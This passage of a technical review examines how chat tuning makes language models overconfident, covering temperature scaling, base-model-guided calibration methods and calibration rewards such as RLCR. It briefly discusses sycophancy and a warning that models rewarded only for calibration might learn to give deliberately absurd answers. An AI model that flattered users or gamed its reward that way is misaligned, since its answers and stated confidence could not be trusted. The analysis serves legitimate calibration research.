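Their explanation is that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. This is partly reasonable for answers the model really gave, because a model that gets 80% of questions right should have more confidence in its own answer than in a random option. The assumption fails in the main MMLU test because the researchers placed each option, including the three wrong ones, in the assistant's turn. A model that gave 80% confidence to every answer it appeared to have given would have an ECE of 0.55 in that test, even if 80% was about right for its own answers. The first row of the table therefore probably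 overstates the problem for ordinary users. The tests without options are closer to ordinary use, and the effect is mostly smaller there but does not disappear.

For percentages and phrases, the question is also worded differently, with "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, and the first prompt has an extra turn. Position, wording and the number of turns could each contribute.

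A separate experiment also suggests that it matters whose answer the model is judging. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21. When the prompt offered no advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. But when it was told that the visible answer came from another language model, it changed its answer 33% of the time, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden.

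Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They used an easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, and replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. The model changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they left the right answer in place, so it was using the question as well as its apparent earlier reply. They found the same tendency to stick with visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Neither group tested base models for this tendency, so nobody has shown that chat tuning causes the ownership effect.

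### Deference to users

The models were more confident in their own answers than in the user's. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the person they are talking to, is common in chat models but should have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore reject it as the main influence on the ratings, and the result does rule it out as the cause of the higher ratings in the assistant's turn. But the user presents the answer as part of a quiz question, without claiming to believe it, so the model has little to defer to.

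The same model can both favor its own answer and give too much weight to contrary advice. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreeing advice changed it only about 1.1 times as much. A general tendency to agree would have made Gemma overreact to both kinds of advice. Contrary advice made it switch answers 85% of the time when its own answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause the oversensitivity to criticism, but they did not compare models trained with and without it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sycophancy and the conversational format as separate causes of miscalibration.

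### Whether moving the answer makes the ratings more useful

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using the ownership effect as a remedy. After a model answers, a developer would put the answer in the user's message of a new prompt and ask the model for its confidence. This needs no retraining or access to the weights. On MMLU, it cut the average ECE by about a third for P(True) and for percentages, and by half for phrases. For phrases, the average fell below that of the base models.

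A lower ECE may simply reflect lower ratings. The four options exclude one another, so a consistent model's ratings for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. When ratings are this inflated, subtracting the same amount from each would also improve ECE without changing discrimination.

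The researchers did not report AUROC, which would settle the matter, but their Brier scores are partial evidence. A model that rated every option at 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and its ratings would be useless for choosing between the options. After the change, the average scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than a constant 25%, and only slightly.

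The two Qwen3 models did much better with phrases, scoring 0.060 and 0.064, which requires good discrimination. But the 0.060 is hard to believe. Together with that model's ECE, it implies that the ratings could be used to pick the right option at least 83% of the time, although the model answered only 73% of the questions correctly. Even if both scores are right, moving the answer may not have improved discrimination, because the original ratings might already have put the options in a useful order.

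Other results give little reason for optimism about the remedy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted all the models together and saw no clear separation between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Kim and Kang supplied answers without saying who had written them, and found that stated confidence barely differed between right answers and plausible wrong ones. A fair test would compare the remedy with a simple rescaling of the original ratings, such as the temperature that He and colleagues fitted to match a base model's letter probabilities.

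### Weights and format

The overconfidence persists even when examples and brackets have fixed the answer format, so He and colleagues attribute it almost entirely to changed weights. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures, the weights account for 83% of the rise in ECE for letter probabilities and 92% for P(True). Their share is smaller for stated confidence, at 72% when the model gives a percentage and 70% when it uses a phrase. The template accounts for the rest. In Huang and colleagues' counts of confident errors in written answers, the template's share was much larger, between half and 85%, but their prompts also differed in other ways, and a template can influence more in a written answer than in a single letter.

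These shares do not measure independent causes. A base model has never seen the template's markers, so the template can have its usual effect only after tuning teaches the model how to respond to them. Tuning also seems to make models more sensitive to prompts in general. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that when questions were reworded, the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on the wording than those of its base version. In Kim and Kang's tests, changing the prompt clearly altered the comparison between token and stated confidence, measured by ECE, in 19 of 20 settings for chat models but in only 11 for their base versions.

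Nakkiran and colleagues grouped replies by meaning, and many of the chat models they tested were still overconfident, so differences in wording cannot explain the whole gap. Those models used their chat templates, so some of this overconfidence may come from the template's effect on which answer they chose.

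## Whether the uncertainty is lost or only rescaled

Chat tuning could raise a model's confidence in two ways. It could rescale the scores, so that answers that are right 70% of the time get 95% and answers that are right 60% of the time get 80%. The more doubtful answers would still have lower scores, so a developer could correct all the scores with one formula. Chat tuning could instead give both groups 95%, and then no formula applied to the scores could separate them.

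Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) conclude in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* that chat tuning distorts a model's uncertainty without erasing it. Huang and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is lost for confident errors, because comparing repeated samples practically cannot distinguish them from right answers.

### Temperature scaling

The usual test of the first view is temperature scaling, which divides the logit $z_i$ of every option by the same number $T$ before the model converts the logits into probabilities:

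$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A developer normally chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. With two options, a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 reduces those odds to about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76%.

| Before | After, at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 76% |
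| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

Temperature scaling does not change which option the model prefers, so accuracy stays the same if the model always gives that option. With two options, it also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC does not change. With more options, the order can change, because the effect on each question depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. For example, if the model gives one of four options 95% and splits the rest evenly, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 95% to 63%. Even when the order changes, temperature scaling adds no new information about which answers are right.

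Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration by using the same temperature, 2.5, on all three sets of questions. They noted a similar result on gender bias, where RLHF models had scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature. But they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

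In the earlier DPO example with honest raters, a temperature of 11 would undo the sharpening completely. But in real preference data, raters also reward style, tone and length, and there is no reason to expect those rewards to sharpen every probability equally.

Temperature scaling also fails once probabilities reach 0 or 1. GPT-4o mini, for example, often reports a probability of exactly 1 for its answer. Any finite temperature leaves that probability at 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model may have computed slightly different values before rounding, but a user who sees only the rounded values cannot recover the differences.

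### Why one temperature does not suit every task

Suppose a chat model is 95% confident on two sets of two-option questions, and is right 76% of the time on one and 90% on the other. A temperature of 2.5 lowers its confidence to about 76%, which matches its accuracy on the first set but is 14 points too low on the second. A temperature of about 1.3 would match its accuracy on the second set.

He and colleagues found that the best temperature for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat differed widely across their seven multiple-choice tasks. A temperature of 2.5 on every task was still a strong baseline, because the model was overconfident in general. When they fitted a separate temperature to each task using only five questions with known answers, the method worked badly on some tasks, and on OpenBookQA it left the model worse calibrated than before.

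Five right-or-wrong results are too few to fit a temperature reliably. If the model happens to get all five right, the log loss is lowest when its confidence in each is 100%, so fitting the temperature makes an already overconfident model even more confident.

The right temperature may vary within a single reply. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They trained a small predictor to choose a temperature for each token from the model's internal features, and report that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. This correction can change how answers rank by confidence, so its success is not evidence that tuning merely rescaled confidence uniformly.

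### Using the base model as a guide

A developer who has the base model can fit the chat model's temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of to right-or-wrong results. Each question then provides a full set of target probabilities, which is much more informative than a single success or failure. He and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. For each task, they arranged the same five questions in every possible order and compared the models on the last question of each sequence, after the base model had seen four solved examples.

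This was the only method they tried that improved on the uncorrected model in all seven tasks, and it worked best in most of them. It still needed answers for the examples in the prompt. It also depends on the base model being well calibrated on the task, and He and colleagues acknowledge that not every base model is.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit the temperature on questions without known answers. They found that matching the base model on every question made chat models underconfident, and they blame the questions on which the two models disagree. Say the base model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, while the chat model prefers B with 90%. The 40% is the base model's confidence in an answer it rejected, and a more capable chat model may be right to prefer B. Raising the temperature brings B down towards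 50% but never below it, so the fit on this question improves as the temperature rises without limit. (Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but it is guaranteed only for two. With more, a finite temperature can fit better if the chat model ranks the base model's favourite a close second.)

The paper's method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature fitted for each subject.

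| Chat model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to known answers | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

DACA did about as well as fitting to known answers, although each subject had only a few questions to fit on. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, because ECE on a few hundred questions is well above zero even for a calibrated model.

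Keeping only the questions on which the two models give the same answer introduces a bias. Suppose the base model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. A stronger chat model agrees with 54 of those right answers and with 16 of the 40 wrong ones. The shared answer is right in 54 of 70 cases, or 77%, but the base model's confidence in it is still 60%. Fitting the chat model's confidence to that 60% makes it too cautious on these questions. The chat model may be less accurate on the other questions, which can partly offset this error, but a calibrated base model does not guarantee a calibrated result.

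The guide doesn't have to be the chat model's own base model. Luo and colleagues corrected GPT-4o on medical questions using three small open base models in turn. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B, the best calibrated of the three. The method can therefore be used on commercial models whose base versions are private, provided the company releases token probabilities.

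Luo and colleagues also count the correction as beneficial because answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate after it. Much of that gain arises because the correction lowers the scores, so fewer answers pass the same threshold. A developer could have selected nearly the same answers from the uncorrected scores by setting a higher threshold.

### Looking inside the network

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) based a later method, presented in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, on differences between base and chat models across layers. They used the logit lens to compare the answer probabilities of the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B at every layer. When the two models chose the same option, their probabilities stayed close at every layer, but the chat model ended up more confident. When the models chose different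 options, their probabilities stayed close through the early layers and then diverged sharply at an intermediate one.

If this pattern is general, both views are partly right. When the base and tuned models give the same answer, tuning mostly inflates the confidence in it. On other questions tuning changes the answer, and the base model's confidence is a poor guide to how often the new answer is right.

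The method, called Dual-Align, still fits only one temperature, but it uses both kinds of question. Where the models diverge little, it matches the final probabilities, as DACA does. Where they diverge sharply, it gives more weight to matching how evenly the chosen option's logit is spread across the layers after the point of divergence, adjusting the temperature until this spread resembles the base model's. The ECE figures below are for MMLU.

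| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted to known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align came close to the result with known answers for two of the three models. The evidence that finding the point of divergence for each question matters is less clear. The version that does this has an ECE of 0.029 in the main results for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.024 in a later comparison, while a version that always starts three quarters of the way through the network has an ECE of 0.028.

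A developer who has the temperature can apply it without the base model or any extra computation, but fitting it requires the internal states of both models, which outsiders don't have for commercial systems.

The last column is the best evidence here for the rescaling view. Fitting a single number using known answers removed between 78% and 86% of the calibration error in all three models. However, confidence scores can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, so this result doesn't show whether tuning damaged discrimination.

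### Whether confidence still predicts correctness

Plaut and colleagues measured discrimination in 14 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on five sets of multiple-choice questions with two prompt wordings. They included no solved examples in the prompts and measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident. The table gives the average accuracy and AUROC for seven of them.

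| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, AUROC correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83), while calibration error had no significant correlation with it. Plaut and colleagues therefore expect that as models improve, they will get better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, but not better calibrated.

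The confidence scores were good enough for deciding when a model should abstain. Plaut and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus two for an error. They used 20 questions with known answers to choose the confidence level below which the model should abstain. Abstaining this way raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's result from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. Gains for the weakest models mean little, because a model with a negative total can reach zero by never answering.

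These results show that chat models keep useful information about their errors, but not how much they lost in tuning, because Plaut and colleagues tested no base models. If tuning had lowered a model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.71, they would have measured only the 0.71. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar accuracy but very different AUROCs, so something besides accuracy affects AUROC, and the method of chat tuning may be one such factor.

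Some studies compare the same model before and after further training. Tian and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B was generally worse than the base version, both in calibration and in how well its confidence scores worked for choosing which answers to keep. The second measure depends on accuracy as well as discrimination. In Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, further DPO lowered a chat model's AUROC only slightly.

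The 2025 study by Luo and colleagues has a more informative comparison, though they don't discuss it in these terms. They applied DACA to the Allen Institute's chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, using medical questions.

| Version | ECE, before → after correction | Brier score, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
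| SFT and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO raised the ECE by ten points and made the Brier score much worse. Temperature scaling each version separately made their Brier scores almost identical. If DPO had made the model's confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, its Brier score should have stayed worse even after scaling. Most of the damage DPO added was therefore a change in the scale of the model's confidence, unless a rise in accuracy hid a loss of discrimination. The comparison starts after SFT, so it can't show what SFT did.

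### Why repeated samples tell less

The main evidence that uncertainty is lost comes from repeated sampling. Huang and colleagues use semantic entropy, which rises as the sampled replies spread over more meanings, and report an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models, though the chat figure may apply only to confident answers.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives similar results for chat-tuned models, with AUROCs between about 0.52 and 0.55. Even at a sampling temperature of 1.5, all the replies were grouped as having the same meaning on 38% of questions. When all the replies have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

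But the collapse does not always happen. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy for one chat model was 0.703 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but 0.525 on GSM8K and 0.544 on a set of open factual questions. Some of Huang and colleagues' questions came from TriviaQA, so the subject matter alone cannot explain their result.

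These findings can be consistent with those of Plaut and colleagues, because a few samples contain less information than the probabilities they are drawn from. Suppose a chat model gives each of its right answers a probability of 99.9% and each of its wrong ones 97%. Those probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If we draw ten samples per question, all ten agree for 99% of the right answers but also for 74% of the wrong ones, and the AUROC of semantic entropy is only about 0.63. Huang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since among the confident answers, token confidence separated right from wrong better than agreement between samples did.

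If this were the whole explanation, more samples would help, because rare disagreements would eventually appear. *The Alignment Tax* found instead that the AUROC levelled off at about 0.55. Some chat models apparently repeat certain errors as consistently as they repeat facts. In those cases, a user who can only resample the answers has no useful measure of uncertainty, even if some uncertainty survives in the token probabilities or the network's internal states.

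### Whether stated confidence escapes the problem

A user who cannot see the probabilities or the internal states can still ask the model how sure it is. Raising the temperature does little to correct the confidence the model states in reply. Zhou and colleagues tried the highest temperature settings available, and the models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which can weaken a preference for "I'm certain" without reversing it, but it does not make the wording depend on whether the answer is likely to be right.

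In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported a more hopeful result for confidence stated as a number. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. According to their abstract, stated confidence often had half the calibration error of the models' conditional probabilities, which they estimated by sampling answers repeatedly.

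Each cell below gives three ECE values. The first is for sampled-answer confidence, the second is for stated confidence when the model gave one guess, and the third is for stated confidence when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. For the third, the researchers scored the guess with the highest probability.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
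| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With one guess, stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons but halved the error in only 3. With four guesses, it did so in 8. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model consider alternatives, an idea that Tian and colleagues took from research on human overconfidence. Having to divide its confidence among four answers makes it harder for a model to put 95% on the first.

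Stated confidence did less well at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they withheld the least confident ones. On TriviaQA, sampled-answer confidence beat the one-guess method for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama-2-Chat, by a large margin for Claude 1 (0.915 against 0.839). On TruthfulQA, the one-guess method did better for every model except Claude 1. So a lower calibration error did not reliably mean more information about which answers were right.

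Later comparisons of stated confidence with letter probabilities gave mixed results. In Luo and colleagues' 2025 tests on MMLU, stated confidence had a higher ECE than uncorrected letter probabilities in three of four models, including Yi-1.5-34B (0.272 versus 0.162). In the 2026 tests, stated confidence was worse for Llama-3.1-8B but better for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B. Xiong and colleagues, as cited by He and colleagues, found that methods based on repeated samples generally outperform stated confidence, and that combining the two improves the estimate further.

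Reasoning before answering might give a model more to base its confidence on. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain its reasoning step by step and answer, then state its confidence in a second turn. ECE was slightly lower on all three datasets than with the same two turns and no explanation (0.110 versus 0.131 on TriviaQA). But on TriviaQA and SciQ, both versions did worse than asking for the answer and confidence together, and they concluded that explanations did not noticeably help. This is weak evidence about newer models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, because the study used short factual questions and a 2023 model that explained itself only because the prompt told it to. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* reports that the newer models' confidence is most useful after the reasoning.

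Tian and colleagues' finding and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that chat tuning made stated confidence worse can both be true, because the two studies compare different things. These invented calibration errors illustrate the difference.

| Version | Answer probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Chat | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Tian and colleagues found that a chat model's stated confidence was often better calibrated than its answer probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a chat model stated its confidence less accurately than its base model did. Both can be true if tuning harms the answer probabilities more than the stated confidence. Someone who has only the chat model may then do better to use its stated confidence, even though tuning has damaged that too, perhaps partly because reward models give higher scores to answers that state high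 confidence.

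## Whether rewarding calibration brings it back

Attempts to reduce overconfidence also test the explanations for it. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C correct a biased reward, and Huang and colleagues' capped DPO limits how far training widens a margin, so each removes one source of pressure towards overconfidence. If the basic problem is that the reward doesn't penalise miscalibration, adding a proper scoring rule should calibrate a model without making its answers worse. Several groups have tried this since 2025, nearly always by applying the rule to the confidence that a model states as a number.

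### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward was

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The table shows the reward for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

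| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A reward for correctness alone would average 0.70 in every row. With the penalty, the model does best by stating 0.70. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

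$$p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term disappears when $q = p$, which leaves $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, a model that states its confidence accurately gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs the correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, a calibrated answer that is right 70% of the time would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained only for calibration might learn to give such absurd answers.

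They also prove that the scoring rule has to be bounded. If the penalty were log loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is again worse than the absurd answer's 0. With correctness and the penalty weighted equally, the same would be true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

### Results inside and outside the training tasks

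Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with a modified version of GRPO without a KL penalty. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so the model often had a visible reason for doubt. The other runs used 15,000 mathematics problems. "Elsewhere" in the table is the average over five or six sets of questions from outside the training task.

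| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None (tested on mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
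| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

As predicted, RLCR greatly reduced the ECE on the training tasks, and it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The models trained only for correctness apparently stated almost 100% confidence in every answer, since their accuracy and ECE add up to about 100%.

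However, RLCR taught the model a new skill rather than restoring an old one, because the base model's stated confidence was already badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA. The correctness reward raised ECE only on tasks the model wasn't trained on. On the training tasks, ECE fell because accuracy improved while confidence was already close to its maximum.

The benefit partly carried over to other tasks. On tasks outside mathematics, the RLCR model trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28, slightly worse than the score of about 0.25 it would have got by stating 51% for every answer. The one trained on HotpotQA scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 56%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training tasks is often still high, and that the model may state high confidence in several contradictory answers to the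 same question.

RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, which could have improved calibration even without the change in reward. The researchers gave the correctness-only HotpotQA model the same analysis instructions, and its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from training. However, the correctness-only model had never practised stating its confidence, so a stricter comparison would have given both models that practice.

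### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the trade-off between accuracy and calibration by leaving the model's answers unchanged. The model first answers a question and then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the second step. The reward is $\log \hat{p}$ for a right answer and $\log(1 - \hat{p})$ for a wrong one, where $\hat{p}$ is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so for answers that are right 70% of the time, the average reward is highest when $\hat{p}$ is 0.70. The model can't increase its reward by giving a bad answer, because the answer is fixed before the reward applies. The researchers clip $\hat{p}$ just short of 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

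A chat-tuned Llama-3-8B was trained on TriviaQA, then tested on new TriviaQA questions, CommonsenseQA, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Test | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 |
| MedQA | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. The large rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in ECE, because giving 63% confidence for every answer could also have lowered ECE. The chat model must have already had information about its errors that it did not express, and training drew on that information. On the other two datasets, AUROC rose much less, and on CommonsenseQA the ECE did not improve.

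In the same TriviaQA comparison, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, about the same as the untrained model. Both methods use a reward model to score answers, whereas the new reward depends on whether the answer is right. That difference may explain the gap between their results and those of the new reward, and it suggests that removing a bias against low confidence is not enough to teach a model when low confidence is appropriate.

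The method also reduced calibration error in four other chat models, but left more of it in some than in others. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.533 to 0.148 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### Models that never state a low confidence

A reward can only reinforce what the model already writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from three recent open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even among replies with wrong answers.

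To see why that slows learning, take a model that states either 95% or 70% for answers that are right 70% of the time. The pressure to state 70% more often is

$$\pi\,(u - \bar{u}),$$

where $\pi$ is how often the model states 70%, $u$ is the average calibration reward for doing so and $\bar{u}$ is the model's average calibration reward overall. If the model states the two figures equally often, the pressure is about 0.016. If it states 70% only once in a hundred replies, the pressure is 0.0006, or 25 times weaker. The reward is still correct, but the model rarely tries the behaviour that would earn it.

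Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of supervised tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. For each training question, they sample 50 replies and give each one a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 70% of the replies are right, a right reply gets a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35, and the average target is still 0.70. They draw equal numbers of replies for each target so that the training data covers the whole range. They train the model on the target confidence for every reply, but on the reasoning of correct replies only.

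The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematical questions and eight sets of general ones. The training started from the finished reasoning model rather than its base model.

| Version | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, general | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
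| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

These figures confirm Damani and colleagues' main result on a different model. RLCR more than halved the ECE on mathematics without reducing accuracy, and the improvement outside mathematics was again smaller. Adding CalibSFT helped with all five calibration rewards that Wang and colleagues tried. Damani and colleagues had also tested a supervised warm-up, using 500 examples, but their model's accuracy outside mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

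Wang and colleagues argue that RLCR alone mostly shifts the model's confidence between a few high values, and they report that AUROC did not rise during training. Their test results are more favourable, with AUROC on mathematics rising from 0.719 to 0.824. But the model remained poor at recognising hard tasks. Its accuracy on one difficult mathematics set was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

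*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several less successful attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model with an RLCR-style reward. In the longest, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised tuning from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031. The researchers describe their reinforcement learning runs as lightly tuned, so the failure does not refute the method. It fits the view that a model has to state low confidence sometimes before a reward can teach it when to do so.

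The training algorithm may also contribute to overconfidence. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division can push stated probabilities to extremes even under a proper scoring rule.

*RL-ARC* (2026) applies a Brier-based reward to the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as with its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that training confidence through words is inefficient and replaces them with a numerical output that training can adjust directly.

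### Calibrated statements with sharp answers

A calibration reward of this kind does not reward a model for making its answer probabilities calibrated. In the earlier group of questions, one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Under RLCR, if the model states its confidence accurately, the first answer gets an average reward of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the second gets $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The difference is 0.20, the same as with a plain correctness reward, so training to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.05 would still raise the first answer from 60% of replies to 98.8%.

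The model would give that answer almost every time and state 60% confidence in it. The stated figure would be calibrated, but token confidence and agreement between samples would both be close to 100%.

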